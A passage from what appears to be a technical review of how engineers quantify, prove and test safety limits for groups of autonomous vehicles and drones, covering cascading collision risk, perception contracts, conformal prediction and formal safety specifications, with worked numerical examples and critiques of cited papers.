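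In *Risk of Cascading Collisions in Network of Vehicles with Delayed Communication*, Liu, Somarakis and Motee (2023) turn the average value-at-risk into an index:

risk = r / (average value-at-risk) − c

A negative result counts as zero. The risk is infinite if the average value-at-risk is zero or less, which means that the average of the worst cases is a collision. The constant c sets where the alarm zone begins. With the paper's value of 1.1, the 20 m gap has a risk of 0.44.

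### One collision given another

The group's first paper on this subject, Liu, Somarakis and Motee (2021), in *Risk of Cascading Failures in Time-Delayed Vehicle Platooning*, asks how the risk for one pair of cars changes when another pair has collided. Its cars use a version of the consensus model in which their neighbours' delayed positions and speeds determine their acceleration. All the gaps then have normal distributions in the long run, and a standard formula gives the effect of learning that gap i has a certain size:

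expected gap j = r + ρ × (σ_j / σ_i) × (gap i − r)

variance of gap j = σ_j² × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two gaps. Suppose both normally average 20 m with a standard deviation of 4 m, and gap i has shrunk to zero:

| Correlation | Expected gap j | Average value-at-risk | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | 13.0 m | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 14 m | 7.3 m | 1.64 |
| 0.8 | 4 m | −0.2 m | infinite |
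| −0.5 | 30 m | 23.9 m | 0 |

Liu and colleagues show that the correlation between gaps doesn't depend on the strength of the noise if every car has the same noise. Stronger noise makes a first collision more likely, but the links and the delay determine how strongly the other gaps tend to shrink when one gap shrinks.

If every car is linked to every other, adjacent gaps have a correlation of −0.5 and all other pairs of gaps are uncorrelated. Adjacent gaps share a car, and when that car falls back, the gap behind it shrinks and the gap ahead grows. If each car is linked only to the cars directly ahead and behind, the correlations are positive, because a slow wave can squeeze many gaps at once.

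The difference is large. The table below gives results from the group's formulas for 20 cars with a target gap of 2 m, after the middle pair (pair 10) has collided. The calculation uses the group's settings for a line but leaves out the 0.04 s delay, which is too short to change the results much.

| Pair | Line: average of worst 10%, before | Line: expected gap, after | Line: average of worst 10%, after | All linked: expected gap, after |
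|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.72 m | 0.20 m | 0.08 m | 3.0 m |
| 12 | 1.73 m | 0.40 m | 0.24 m | 2.0 m |
| 15 | 1.76 m | 1.00 m | 0.80 m | 2.0 m |
| 19 | 1.88 m | 1.80 m | 1.68 m | 2.0 m |

When the cars are linked in a line, the next gap is expected to be only a tenth of its normal size, and the effect fades steadily with distance. If every car is linked to every other, only the adjacent gaps change, and they get larger.

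That last result shows a weakness of the model. The model describes what to expect of one gap given the size of another, while every car keeps following the same rule. It leaves out wreckage, emergency braking and damaged sensors, so the result isn't evidence that the safest place in a fully linked platoon is next to a crash.

### Where the first collision happens

In a line of vehicles, a collision at either end is worse for the others than one in the middle. Liu and colleagues found this with 50 vehicles, and the 20-car calculation gives the same result. If the pair at one end collides, the expected gap between the next pair is 0.11 m instead of 0.20 m.

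The effect of several collisions is less clear. In *Emergence of Cascading Risk and Role of Spatial Locations of Collisions*, Liu, Somarakis and Motee (2022) tried every way of placing five collisions in platoons of 10 and of 50 vehicles. In most of the networks they tested, the average risk to the remaining pairs was higher when the collisions were close together, so they recommended keeping collisions spread out on highways. In their 2023 paper, they simulated ten collisions among 20 vehicles, in two clusters of five that they moved gradually apart. The risk on a line rose as the clusters separated, so they recommended keeping collisions close together.

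For a line, the later advice fits the model better. When there is no delay, the expected size of each gap is a linear interpolation between the gaps of the nearest collided pairs on either side. So if two pairs have collided, every gap between them has an expected size of zero, but if they are adjacent, there are no gaps between them.

The same reasoning helps explain a contradiction in the 2023 paper, which reports in one place that more collisions lower the risk on a line and in another that they raise it. Suppose a block of collisions grows from one pair to ten, starting at one end of the 20-car line. The expected gap right behind the block rises from 0.11 m to 0.20 m, so the cars there become slightly safer. But the expected gap of pair 15 falls from 1.47 m to 1.00 m, so cars further away become less safe.

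The group also looked at which extra links would help. When they added one link to a line of 20 vehicles, a longer link always reduced the risk of a first collision more, but a medium-length link reduced the risk of further collisions the most. In the 50-vehicle simulations, linking a pair to more vehicles on its own side of the collisions lowered the pair's risk, while linking it to vehicles on the far side raised it. The choice is difficult in practice because engineers have to make it before anyone knows where the first collision will be.

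In the first paper, the heights of the risk curves for the fully linked platoon and the line aren't comparable, because the two had different noise strengths (10 and 0.4), delays and risk levels. With equal noise and no delay, a gap in the middle of a 20-car line would have a standard deviation about 32 times as large as in the fully linked platoon, partly because each fully linked car responds to 19 others at full strength. Responding that strongly would be dangerous with a long enough delay.

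### Updating the risk as failures appear

The 2026 paper returns to agents trying to agree on a time, and counts an agent as failed if it is too far above or below the group average. Suppose the first agent in the line of four is 2 units above the average. With no delay, the expected positions of the other three are 0.29 above, 0.86 below and 1.43 below. If all four are linked to each other, the other three are each expected to be 0.67 below. Part of this "cascade" is just arithmetic, because distances above and below an average always cancel out.

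In networks of 20 agents, Liu and colleagues found that the risk was concentrated around the failed agent when the agents were linked in a line, and was the same for every remaining agent when all of them were linked to each other. In a star, where all the others communicate through one central agent, the central agent had the highest risk. Denser links sometimes raised the risk near the failed agents, because the delay made the agents' movements more strongly correlated.

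When another agent fails, a monitoring system could recalculate everything from scratch, but this gets slow in a large group with many failures. The 2026 paper gives a one-step update instead. If agent k has just failed at position y_k, the new estimates for agent j are

new mean_j = old mean_j + (C_jk / V_k) × (y_k − old mean_k)

new variance_j = old variance_j − C_jk² / V_k

V_k is the variance of agent k, and C_jk is the covariance of agents j and k, both given the failures already known. The update moves the estimate for j in proportion to the difference between k's actual and expected positions.

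In the line of four, suppose the second agent then turns up 1.5 units above the average instead of the expected 0.29. V_k is 0.179 and C_jk is −0.036 for the third agent, so its expected position moves from −0.86 to

−0.86 − 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.29) = −1.10

Its variance falls from 0.107 to 0.100. The calculation is faster than a full recalculation and gives exactly the same result, but it is only as accurate as the covariances it starts from, which come from the noise model.

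### The best achievable risk

Delay limits how steady any network can be. Liu and colleagues prove that with n agents, each agent's variance is at least

(n − 1) / n × 1.53 × b² × τ

For four agents with b = 1 and a delay of 0.35 s, this lower limit on the variance is 0.40 per agent, or 1.61 in total. The fully linked group with links of strength 0.53 reaches the limit, so no other choice of links could reduce the variance further. To reduce it further, engineers would have to shorten the delay or reduce the disturbances.

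The delay matters even more for platoons. In the 2023 analysis, the smallest achievable variance is proportional to the cube of the delay, τ³, so halving the delay would cut that variance to an eighth, provided engineers also readjust how strongly the cars react.

The group uses the limits on variance to derive a lower limit on the risk after a failure. They checked it on 10,000 random networks of 20 agents, which gave 3.8 million pairs of a failed and a remaining agent, and found no violations. The limit was close to the actual risk in densely linked networks and further from it in sparse ones. An engineer could use it to reject an impossible safety target without trying every network.

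A design that passes this check may still be unsafe. When two agents are negatively correlated, the limit is zero, so the check rules out no designs. This limit seems weaker than necessary for the meeting problem, because a deviation in either direction counts as a failure and the sign of the correlation doesn't affect the risk.

### How well the noise fits learned perception

All these results assume that random disturbances are normally distributed with mean zero and independent of both the past and the agents' states. These disturbances also act directly on each agent's motion, like gusts of wind, whereas a perception error first changes what the agent believes about its neighbours. The 2023 paper lists perception uncertainty and non-normal noise as future work.

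The simpler noise model can be justified when an agent responds slowly and its perception errors are small, numerous and nearly independent, because their combined effect will be approximately normally distributed. Errors from learned components often don't meet these conditions.

Bias is perhaps the clearest problem. Suppose four drones try to stay at the same height, each responding to the other three with links of strength 1. The camera on drone 1 places every other drone 0.2 m too high, so drone 1 keeps climbing to join them, and they follow it. The group rises at 0.15 m/s for as long as the bias lasts. But drone 1 stays only 0.11 m above the group average and the others 0.04 m below it, so a risk measure based on distances from the average would stay low throughout the climb.

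A model can also underestimate the effect of errors that persist. Suppose an agent corrects disagreements at a rate of 1 per second, and its perception errors typically last about a second. If an engineer records those errors every 0.1 s and treats each one as independent, the model will understate the variance of the agent's position by a factor of ten. A region meant to contain 95% of positions would then contain about 46%. This mistake would be easy to make, since tracking errors tend to persist, as Da Silva Martins and colleagues pointed out.

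Perception can also get worse as the agents drift apart, because distant objects are harder to locate. Suppose the variance that the noise adds each second is b² + s²x², where x is the distance from the right position. For an agent that corrects at rate λ without delay, the variance of its position is then

b² / (2λ − s²)

With b = 1 and λ = 1, it is 0.5 when s = 0 and 1.0 when s = 1, and it grows without limit as s² approaches 2. The usual formula ignores s and would give 0.5 for every value of s.

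Errors can also depend on location. If a shadow under a bridge makes every car in a platoon brake slightly, each car adds its own slowdown to the one it receives from the car ahead. If each adds 0.1 m/s, and the slowdowns coincide and neither grow nor shrink from car to car, the tenth car slows by 1 m/s. If the errors were independent and as likely to speed a car up as to slow it down, the tenth car's speed would typically change by only about 0.3 m/s.

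Another difficulty is that noise of the kind modeled would essentially never cause the failures being studied. In the 20-agent simulations of 2026, the failed agent was 4 units from the average. Because the noise was so weak, that distance is more than 200 standard deviations on a line and about 1,400 in a fully linked group. In the 2023 settings for a line, a collision in the middle is about 13 standard deviations from the normal gap.

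Something outside the model, such as a broken sensor or a detector that misses the car ahead, would have to cause them. In that case, the correlations produced by ordinary noise may be of little use for predicting what happens next. For example, if an agent's software gets stuck on a wrong meeting time, the others will gradually move to that time, but the formula for a fully linked group predicts that they will be on the opposite side of the average from the stuck agent.

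The published simulations mostly evaluate the model's own formulas, so they reveal little about how much this matters. Independent tests on real vehicles would be useful, especially because Nader Motee of Lehigh University is an author of every paper in this series.

### The robust versions of 2025

One reply to these objections is that engineers don't need to know the exact distribution of the noise. They can specify a set of plausible distributions and calculate the risk for the worst one. Pandey and Motee (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Cascading Risk Quantification in Multi-Agent Rendezvous*, do this for the meeting problem. They still assume normal noise that averages zero, but allow its variance to differ from the estimate b₀²:

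b₀² × (1 − ε) ≤ b² ≤ b₀² × (1 + ε)

Their measure of risk is the largest expected deviation of one agent, given that another has failed, minus the deviation that the group can tolerate. In simulations with 21 agents, they assumed that the middle agent had failed and used ε = 0.3 for the main results. This allows for a variance 30% above the estimate (a standard deviation 14% above). As expected, a larger ε gave a higher risk.

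They also confirmed that stronger links can increase the worst-case risk. With their delay of 0.05 s, a fully linked group of 21 agents with links of strength 1 has λτ = 1.05, which is above the best value of 0.74, so weakening every link by about 30% would reduce the group's variance. Agents in a line could have links more than three times as strong before λτ exceeded 0.74 for any pattern of disagreement.

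This version covers noise that is somewhat stronger than engineers thought, which is one form of overconfidence. But ε must be less than 1, so the true variance must be less than twice the estimate. Car A's true standard deviation is 0.6 m instead of the 0.3 m it reports, which makes its true variance four times the reported one. If an engineer used A's figure as the estimate, no permitted ε would cover this. An engineer who already suspected the problem could start from 2.5 times the reported variance and set ε to 0.6, which covers everything from the reported variance to four times as much.

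The method doesn't cover bias, because every distribution in the set averages zero. It also leaves out errors that persist, errors that depend on the scene or on the agents' positions, and distributions that produce extreme errors more often than a normal distribution does.

The analysis handles shared errors only slightly better. An early step allows a little correlation between the agents' disturbances, but with 21 agents and ε = 0.3, the limit is about 0.04 if every pair is equally correlated. Errors in cars that run the same detector could easily be more correlated than that. The final formulas assume no correlation at all.

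Pandey and Motee's November 2025 follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Cascading Risk in Multi-Agent Rendezvous*, allows the system's parameters to vary within known limits around their expected values. The analysis therefore depends less on exact settings, but it still uses a normal distribution to model how risk passes between two agents. Even with wider limits, it wouldn't cover the climbing drones, because their error is a constant offset in one camera.

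## Proving limits on collective failure

The risk formulas for platoons and formations assume noise with a known distribution, but errors from learned components often don't follow it. A proof can instead assume only a maximum error size. For example, if no drone misjudges another's position by more than 0.5 m, engineers may be able to prove that the drones never collide, even if the errors are biased, persistent or the same in every drone.

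Such a proof needs a model of how the agents move, a bound on their perception errors and a precise definition of "safe". Suppose car B needs 8 m to stop, and brakes as soon as its detector places a parked van within 10 m. If the detector never overestimates the distance by more than 1.5 m, the van is at least 8.5 m away when B brakes, and B stops at least 0.5 m short of it. Here the stopping distance is the model of motion, 1.5 m is the error bound, and "safe" means B doesn't touch the van. If the detector can overestimate by 2.5 m, the proof fails and B may hit the van.

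The error bound is usually the hardest part, because nobody can calculate a large neural network's output for every possible image. Engineers have to estimate the bound from samples.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns to each true state a set that should contain whatever the component reports there. For B's detector, the set for a van d metres away is every distance up to d + 1.5 m. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract by two conditions:

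1. Conformance: in every state and under every condition in a given range, such as a range of light levels, the component's report lies inside the set.
2. Correctness: the system stays safe even if every report is the worst one in the set.

If both conditions hold, the real system is safe. Splitting the problem lets engineers test the network against the first condition and prove the second without analysing the network. But the conditions conflict, because a larger set of reports is easier to conform to but includes worse reports, which makes safety harder to prove.

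To fit a contract, Li and colleagues sample many states and conditions and record what the component reports in each. They fit one curve to the typical report for each state, then a second curve for the radius of the set, chosen so that a given share of the reports falls inside. This share is the measured conformance p̂. With n samples, the true conformance p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 40,000 samples and δ = 0.1%, the subtracted term is about 0.9 percentage points. Strictly, the formula requires samples that played no part in the fitting, while this procedure uses the same ones for both. With so many samples and simple curves, the difference is probably small.

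The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The procedure began with a wide range of light levels and sun angles, and removed conditions in which perception was poor until it could prove that the aircraft would stay inside its approach corridor. Surprisingly, it removed some conditions with nearly normal light, in which glare from the sun at certain angles hid the runway markings. In dim light, the same sun angles helped. The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but left it in 8 of 10 landings under the removed conditions.

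The proof requires 100% conformance, but the measured rate was 92.4%. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 reports fell inside the contract, which leaves about 14 reports per landing outside it. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover a typical landing. The simulations suggest that the aircraft can tolerate a few bad reports, but the proof doesn't show this.

A contract also starts from the true state, which isn't available to a drone in flight. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, instead use a neural network that takes the reported position of a landing pad and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. The ellipsoid missed the true position in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. A real quadcopter that used this method landed safely, while a controller that used the reported positions directly failed the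 same task. Their theoretical limit on the miss rate gets worse as the neural network gets larger, so calibrating the ellipsoids on held-out cases by conformal prediction would probably give a more useful guarantee.

### A drone formation

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois had already applied the idea to several agents at once. In *Assuring safety of vision-based swarm formation control*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) studied drones with downward-facing cameras. Each drone looks for features that appear in both its own image and a neighbour's, and uses at least eight matches to calculate where the neighbour is. This software is hand-written, but the proof uses only its measured errors, so the same method could work for a learned component.

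Each drone sets its velocity by adding up how far its neighbours seem to be from where they should be:

velocity_i = Σ_j (p̂_ij − p*_ij)

where p̂_ij is drone i's estimate of drone j's relative position and p*_ij is the desired one.

To bound the error, the researchers placed a second drone at 10,000 random positions within 20 m of the first in the photorealistic simulator AirSim. The worst errors grew with distance and rose sharply at about 14 m, where the two images overlapped too little. They therefore set a separate limit on the error for each band of distances and set no limit beyond the last band.

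Their proof starts from a measure of the group's total disagreement, the sum of the squared deviations of all pairs from their desired relative positions. Without perception errors, this total always falls. With errors of at most γ, each of the N drones can have a velocity that is wrong by up to (N − 1)γ. The total still falls whenever the controller's corrections outweigh these velocity errors, so the drones end up close to the formation. If every drone uses every other as a neighbour, each pair's relative position eventually stays within

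b = γ × √(N(N − 1) / 2)

of the desired one. If b is smaller than the desired distance, the two drones can't meet.

The published derivation loses a factor of two and uses the wrong worst case when it converts the group's total into a limit for one pair. The result still holds because other steps are conservative enough to more than make up for both errors.

A more direct argument gives a much tighter limit. When all the drones are linked, the deviation z between two of them changes as

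dz/dt = −N × z + (difference between their velocity errors)

The last term is at most 2(N − 1)γ, so the deviation eventually settles to at most 2γ(N − 1)/N, which is always less than 2γ. The table shows how large an error each limit allows if the drones should be 5 m apart:

| Drones | Published limit | Direct limit | Largest error allowed, published | Largest error allowed, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
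| 3 | 1.73γ | 1.33γ | 2.9 m | 3.8 m |
| 4 | 2.45γ | 1.50γ | 2.0 m | 3.3 m |
| 10 | 6.71γ | 1.80γ | 0.75 m | 2.8 m |
| 50 | 35γ | 1.96γ | 0.14 m | 2.6 m |

Proving a group of 50 safe looks almost impossible with the published limit, mostly because of the proof rather than the drones. Both limits treat the drones as points, so real drones need extra room for their width. A fully linked group of 50 would also be impractical because only about a dozen drones fit if every pair must be 5 to 14 m apart.

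The proof must also avoid circular reasoning, because the error depends on the distance between drones, which in turn depends on the error. Suppose three drones should be 5 m apart, and errors stay below 0.5 m for distances up to 6 m. The published limit then keeps every distance below 5.87 m, so the 0.5 m bound continues to apply. If fog raises the bound to 0.8 m, the distance could reach 6.39 m. That exceeds 6 m, so the engineer has to try the next range of distances, where errors are larger. This argument covers only drones that are already near their formation, so it doesn't apply to the start of the researchers' simulations, where the drones were in a line with its ends 12 m apart.

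Hsieh and colleagues simulated three drones forming a triangle and four forming a square, running each setting ten times. The distances always stayed within the limits, even when the researchers added fog and recalculated the limits for it. Thicker fog made the formation less steady and widened the limits. Once b exceeds the desired distance, the proof no longer rules out a collision.

In several runs with four drones, the distances came very close to the published limit and exceeded the direct limit, which should hold once the drones have settled. The drones may still have been moving into position, or the simulated drones, which have inertia and correct their course at intervals, may overshoot in a way that neither proof includes. Both proofs assume that a drone changes velocity instantly and receives its neighbours' images without delay. The researchers suggest counting a fixed delay as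 extra perception error, but that works only if the drones can't move far during the delay. With a delay of more than 0.39 s, four fully linked agents of this kind never settle.

The bound on γ also depends on the sample. Suppose 1,000 of the sampled positions fall in the relevant distance band. A new error drawn in the same way has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the largest error among them. Four drones make 12 estimates per round, so at ten rounds a second, one estimate would exceed the bound about every eight seconds if errors were independent. A single bad estimate moves a drone very little before the next one corrects it. Persistent errors are more dangerous, and the sample can't show how long errors last because it consists of separate image pairs.

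### Verification in a new environment

Learned components often cannot guarantee a bound that holds without exception. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely each error is and calculate the lowest probability of success in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. Their work concerns single systems, but it shows what happens to a guarantee when the environment changes. Mitra co-wrote this paper and the three contract papers, so this line of work has had little independent testing.

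The method has three steps:

1. Divide the possible states into tiles, collect position estimates in each, and calculate a range for the probability of each estimate.
2. Use software to find the worst combination of probabilities within those ranges, and calculate the chance of success under it.
3. Collect new data where the system will operate, and estimate the probability that the error rates there still fall inside the ranges.

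The result is a guarantee inside another guarantee, such as "we are 95% confident that at least 70% of runs succeed".

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting either of two barriers. The researchers used 576 tiles with 200 estimates in each. The method guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, but the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs in each of four test sets from the original environment. The guarantee was correct, but anyone relying on it alone would have judged a reliable agent unusable.

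Tile size also greatly affected the guarantee. In a separate comparison using the same agent, the guaranteed success rate was 3.6% with tiles 1.0 units wide, 69.5% with tiles 0.75 units wide, and 99.98% with tiles 0.5 units wide. With large tiles, the software has to allow for the agent being anywhere in the tile, and these allowances accumulate over many steps. A low guarantee may therefore mean either that the system is dangerous or that the grid is too coarse.

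The third step told the original environment apart from ten altered ones, in which the researchers had added a constant offset to the agent's estimates. It gave the original a confidence of 65% to 78% and every altered one 0%. But these cases were easy, since even the smallest offset halved the success rate. The researchers left out smaller offsets because they couldn't clearly label them as inside or outside the original conditions. The scores are also medians across the tiles, so up to half of the tiles could fit worse. The theorem for new environments covers only a stricter method that uses the worst tile.

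A second test used camera images of a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The software guaranteed success with 99.9% probability from two starting points, but at both the car was already near the top and moving at close to its maximum speed.

### Ten predictors at once

Conformal prediction also gives a probability instead of an absolute bound, and it avoids the tiles. It can make a 95% region for one predictor's forecasts, but a group of agents usually needs all its regions to hold at the same time. The union bound gives the guarantee for a group:

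P(at least one region misses) ≤ sum of the individual miss probabilities

Suppose ten predictors each miss 5% of the time. The bound then allows up to a 50% chance that at least one misses, so it guarantees only that all ten prediction regions hold at least 50% of the time. If the misses were independent, all ten would hold about 60% of the time. If the predictors always missed together, all ten would hold 95% of the time.

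For a joint guarantee of 95%, however the errors are correlated, each of the ten predictors needs a guarantee of 99.5%. If the errors are normally distributed, each region then has to extend 2.81 standard deviations to either side instead of 1.96, which makes it 43% wider. Each predictor also needs at least 199 held-out cases instead of 19. If each predictor makes forecasts for six time steps, there are 60 regions, and the minimum rises to 1,199 cases.

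Joint calibration is often a better way to get the same guarantee. An engineer records whole encounters with all ten predictors running and takes the largest of the ten errors in each. Conformal prediction then finds a limit that this largest error, and therefore all ten, will stay below in 95% of encounters. Before comparing the errors, the engineer should divide each one by that predictor's typical error, measured on separate data. Otherwise the least accurate predictor would set the limit for all ten.

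The agents in an encounter can depend on each other in any way, because only the encounters have to be exchangeable. The minimum is again 19 cases, though each case is now a whole encounter, and such recordings may be expensive. How much narrower the regions get depends on the correlation. With plenty of data and normally distributed errors, the half-widths in standard deviations are:

| Correlation between errors | Separate calibration at 99.5% | Joint calibration at 95% |
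|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| 0.8 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 2.81 | 1.96 |

Joint calibration hardly helps if the predictors' errors are independent. It helps most when the predictors tend to miss together, because ten misses in one encounter count as a single failure. Shared errors therefore make the prediction regions smaller, but more predictors miss in each failure. In the 5% of encounters where at least one predictor misses, usually only one does if the errors are independent. An average of 2.3 miss at a correlation of 0.8, and all ten miss at a correlation of 1. A joint guarantee doesn't limit this number, so a group that can survive one bad forecast but not several needs a separate limit on how many predictors miss together.

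The guarantee also applies only to the group the engineers recorded. An eleventh car adds another error and may change how the first ten drive. As with a single predictor, the agents' reactions to the new regions can make the old recordings unrepresentative.

### Writing down what counts as safe

A correct proof can still leave out an important danger. Hsieh and colleagues define safety as a distance greater than zero between any two drones. A group like the earlier one, which climbed steadily because of one biased camera, would count as safe even if it flew into a bridge.

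A formal logic helps by making engineers state a requirement exactly. In STL-GO, the logic of Zhao and colleagues for groups with several interaction graphs, the requirement that at least two others see every drone at all times is

FA_V G_[0,∞] Out_sensing,[2,∞] ⊤

FA_V means "for all agents in the group V", and G_[0,∞] means "at every moment from now on". The operator Out counts the arrows that leave an agent in the sensing graph, and [2,∞] requires at least two. The final symbol, ⊤, means "true", so there is no further condition on the drones those arrows point to.

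The arrows follow the flow of information, so each arrow runs from the drone being seen to the drone that sees it. Replacing the operator Out with In would make the formula require every drone to see at least two others. That requirement could be met even if no drone saw drone 4, for example if drones 1, 2 and 3 all saw each other and drone 4 saw drones 1 and 2.

Engineers can replace ⊤ with a condition on the observers, such as requiring each one to have a radio link to at least one other drone so that it can pass on what it sees. They could also count only arrows with reliability above 90%. If the drones use two kinds of detector, the formula could require at least one observer of each kind. Without that requirement, two observers with the same blind spot would still count as two, even though one difficult scene could mislead both.

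Requiring every drone to have at least two observers "at all times" is stricter than it sounds. If each drone in a group of four independently detects each of the others 95% of the time, a particular drone has at least two observers 99.3% of the time, and all four do at once 97.1% of the time. Over 100 successive moments, if each is independent, the group has only about a 5% chance of meeting the requirement throughout. A more realistic requirement, that no drone goes more than a second without two observers, can also be written in the logic.

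Zhao and colleagues also give each agent a monitor that uses what the agent knows to check a requirement and returns true, false or undetermined. Suppose a drone needs two neighbours with enough battery. If it has only one neighbour, its monitor can return "false" without knowing any battery levels. If it has three and knows the level of only one, the result may be undetermined. Returning "undetermined" is better than guessing, but the method assumes that every agent knows the graphs. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed radio network but much less so for a sensing graph that depends on learned detectors, because a drone that misses a neighbour doesn't know that an arrow has disappeared from the graph.

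### How strongly a requirement holds

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how close the group is to breaking a requirement. Signal temporal logic, which STL-GO extends, has a standard score that does. The score is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it doesn't, and its size shows the margin.

One natural way to score the requirement of two observers is by distance. Suppose drones can see each other up to 20 m away, and three others are 12 m, 17 m and 19 m from drone 1, which puts them within range by margins of 8 m, 3 m and 1 m. Drone 1's score is the second-largest margin, 3 m, because it keeps at least two observers as long as none of the three moves more than 3 m further away. The group's score is the lowest score of any drone at any moment.

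If every drone's estimated position is within 1 m of the truth, the estimated distance between two drones can be off by at most 2 m. A score of 3 m calculated from the estimates therefore proves that the requirement holds. If the 1 m bound comes from a joint region with 95% coverage, the requirement holds with a probability of at least 95%. A score of 1.5 m is smaller than the possible error, so it would not prove whether the requirement holds.

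A planner can use the score by choosing movements that keep it above 2 m. But a single pair of drones determines the score at any moment, so small movements by the others don't change it and the planner gets no guidance on how to move them. Averaging the margins instead would solve this but could hide a failure. If one drone has a margin of 10 m and another has −1 m, the average is 4.5 m, which looks safe.

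Spare observers are another kind of margin, separate from distance. A drone with five observers has three to spare if their cameras fail one at a time. But if all five are 19.5 m away, a gust that carries the drone 1 m farther from them leaves it with no observers.

### What more agents add

Conditions outside the data are a greater threat to a group than to a single agent, because they often affect every member at once. Hsieh and colleagues fitted separate error bounds for each level of fog. Drones that rely on the clear-weather bound would all lose their guarantee in the same fog bank. A monitor that tracks typical errors would react late, because the median error relative to distance stayed about the same in simulation until the thickest fog, while the larger errors grew earlier. A monitor that tracks the largest errors needs more data to confirm a change.

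The work needed for a proof also grows quickly with the number of agents. Peper and colleagues needed 576 tiles for one agent, and already list scale as their main limitation. Two agents would have 331,776 combinations of tiles, and four would have about 110 billion. If one agent's view depends on where the others are, the engineers also need position estimates for each combination. At 200 estimates per combination, two agents would require about 66 million.

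Hsieh and colleagues avoid this growth because their drones are identical and follow a simple rule, so one formula covers any number of them. Where agents differ, engineers can verify each one separately, assuming that its neighbours keep within agreed limits. For example, they could verify car C by assuming that car B never brakes harder than 4 m/s², but they would then have to prove that limit when verifying B.

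This replaces one enormous calculation with many small ones, but it makes each agent more cautious. C has to leave room for B's hardest permitted braking, even if B rarely brakes that hard.

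## Testing for collective failure

In the last example, engineers verified car C by assuming that car B never brakes harder than 4 m/s². If B's detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, B may brake at 8 m/s², and the proof about C no longer applies. A test can still measure how often B brakes like this and what happens to C when it does. The test has to cover the whole group, because good scores for B's detector and C's planner don't show whether C will stop in time.

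### Errors that change the plan

Suppose B turns across the cyclist's path if she is at least 20 m from the point where their paths cross, and otherwise waits. If she is 19.5 m away and B estimates 20.5 m, the 1 m error makes B turn when it should wait. If she is 60 m away and B estimates 50 m, B turns either way, so the 10 m error doesn't affect its decision. A score based on average position error would count the harmless error as ten times worse.

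Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision about an emergency manoeuvre. For one car following another, an error that makes the scene look safer than it is counts when

perceived distance > required safe distance > true distance

Errors in the other direction, such as phantom objects, count if they cause an unnecessary emergency stop.

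This test gives only a yes or no. A graded measure can compare the plan the car made with the plan it would have made from the truth, with both judged in the true scene:

cost of an error = loss(plan made with the error) − loss(plan made with the truth)

The loss for a group has to include what happens to every agent. If B brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, B may lose only a few seconds while C hits B from behind.

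Calculating these losses on the road is slow, so *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPARQ, a neural network trained to approximate them. The researchers removed a road user from a scene of recorded Las Vegas traffic and had a planner make a plan without it. They then scored that plan in the full scene with a ranked list of rules, in which avoiding collisions came first. From 1.5 million such examples, SPARQ learned to class plans as safe, risky or safety-critical.

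SPARQ found 92% of the safety-critical plans, and 72% of the plans it flagged were safety-critical. A more cautious method, which flags any plan that enters the area the missed road user could reach, also found 92%, but only 35% of the plans it flagged were safety-critical. The 2025 version adds closed-loop simulations, in which a car's actions change what it and others perceive next. It reports a fivefold improvement in safety with a 10% loss of driving performance.

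All these results concern one car. SPARQ also depends on a separate monitor to supply the rough position and velocity of whatever the detector missed, and getting that information may be the hardest part. In a group, another car's report could supply it.

### From error rates to hours between collisions

Oboril and colleagues also turn error rates into an expected time between collisions. They multiply the rate of each type of error by the share of driving time in which that error would cause a collision, and add the results:

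collision rate = Σ (error rate × share of time in a dangerous situation)

The mean time between failures is one divided by this rate.

The dangerous situations come from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. Missing the car ahead would be dangerous an estimated 20% of the time, because that car is braking or the gap to it is closing quickly. Human drivers on German motorways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. To limit such accidents to one in a million hours, an automated car could have at most about five severe misses per million hours.

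The researchers then tried an academic lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings. It had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total, or 12 missed frames an hour. In their model, that rate leads to a collision roughly every 25 minutes. They stress that a real car would combine several sensors, and they assumed the worst case, in which every missed car was standing still. They also counted each frame as a separate miss. Counting the three misses instead would give a collision every 2.3 hours, an interval nearly six times as long.

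The model treats errors and dangerous situations as independent, but heavy spray could both hide the car ahead and make it brake. If misses are three times as common in dangerous situations as on average, collisions are three times as frequent as the model predicts.

The model covers a single car, and its numbers could change a lot for a group of cars. Oboril and colleagues largely ignore false alarms because a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h causes a severe collision only if the car behind follows within 20 m. Such errors mattered little in their recordings of human traffic. But 20 m at that speed is about 0.55 seconds, so cars in a platoon with half-second gaps would always be close enough for such a collision.

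Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, add failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to a hazard. Their simulated car moves at random between eight states: at a junction or between junctions, fast or slow, and braking for a hazard or not. They estimated how often it changes state from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the car may detect it at once, detect it late or respond wrongly. These are some of the results after 9,100 hours of driving:

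| Faults in the model | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | about 2% |
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000, and the policy fails at 10⁻⁵ or more | 1.8% | 3% |

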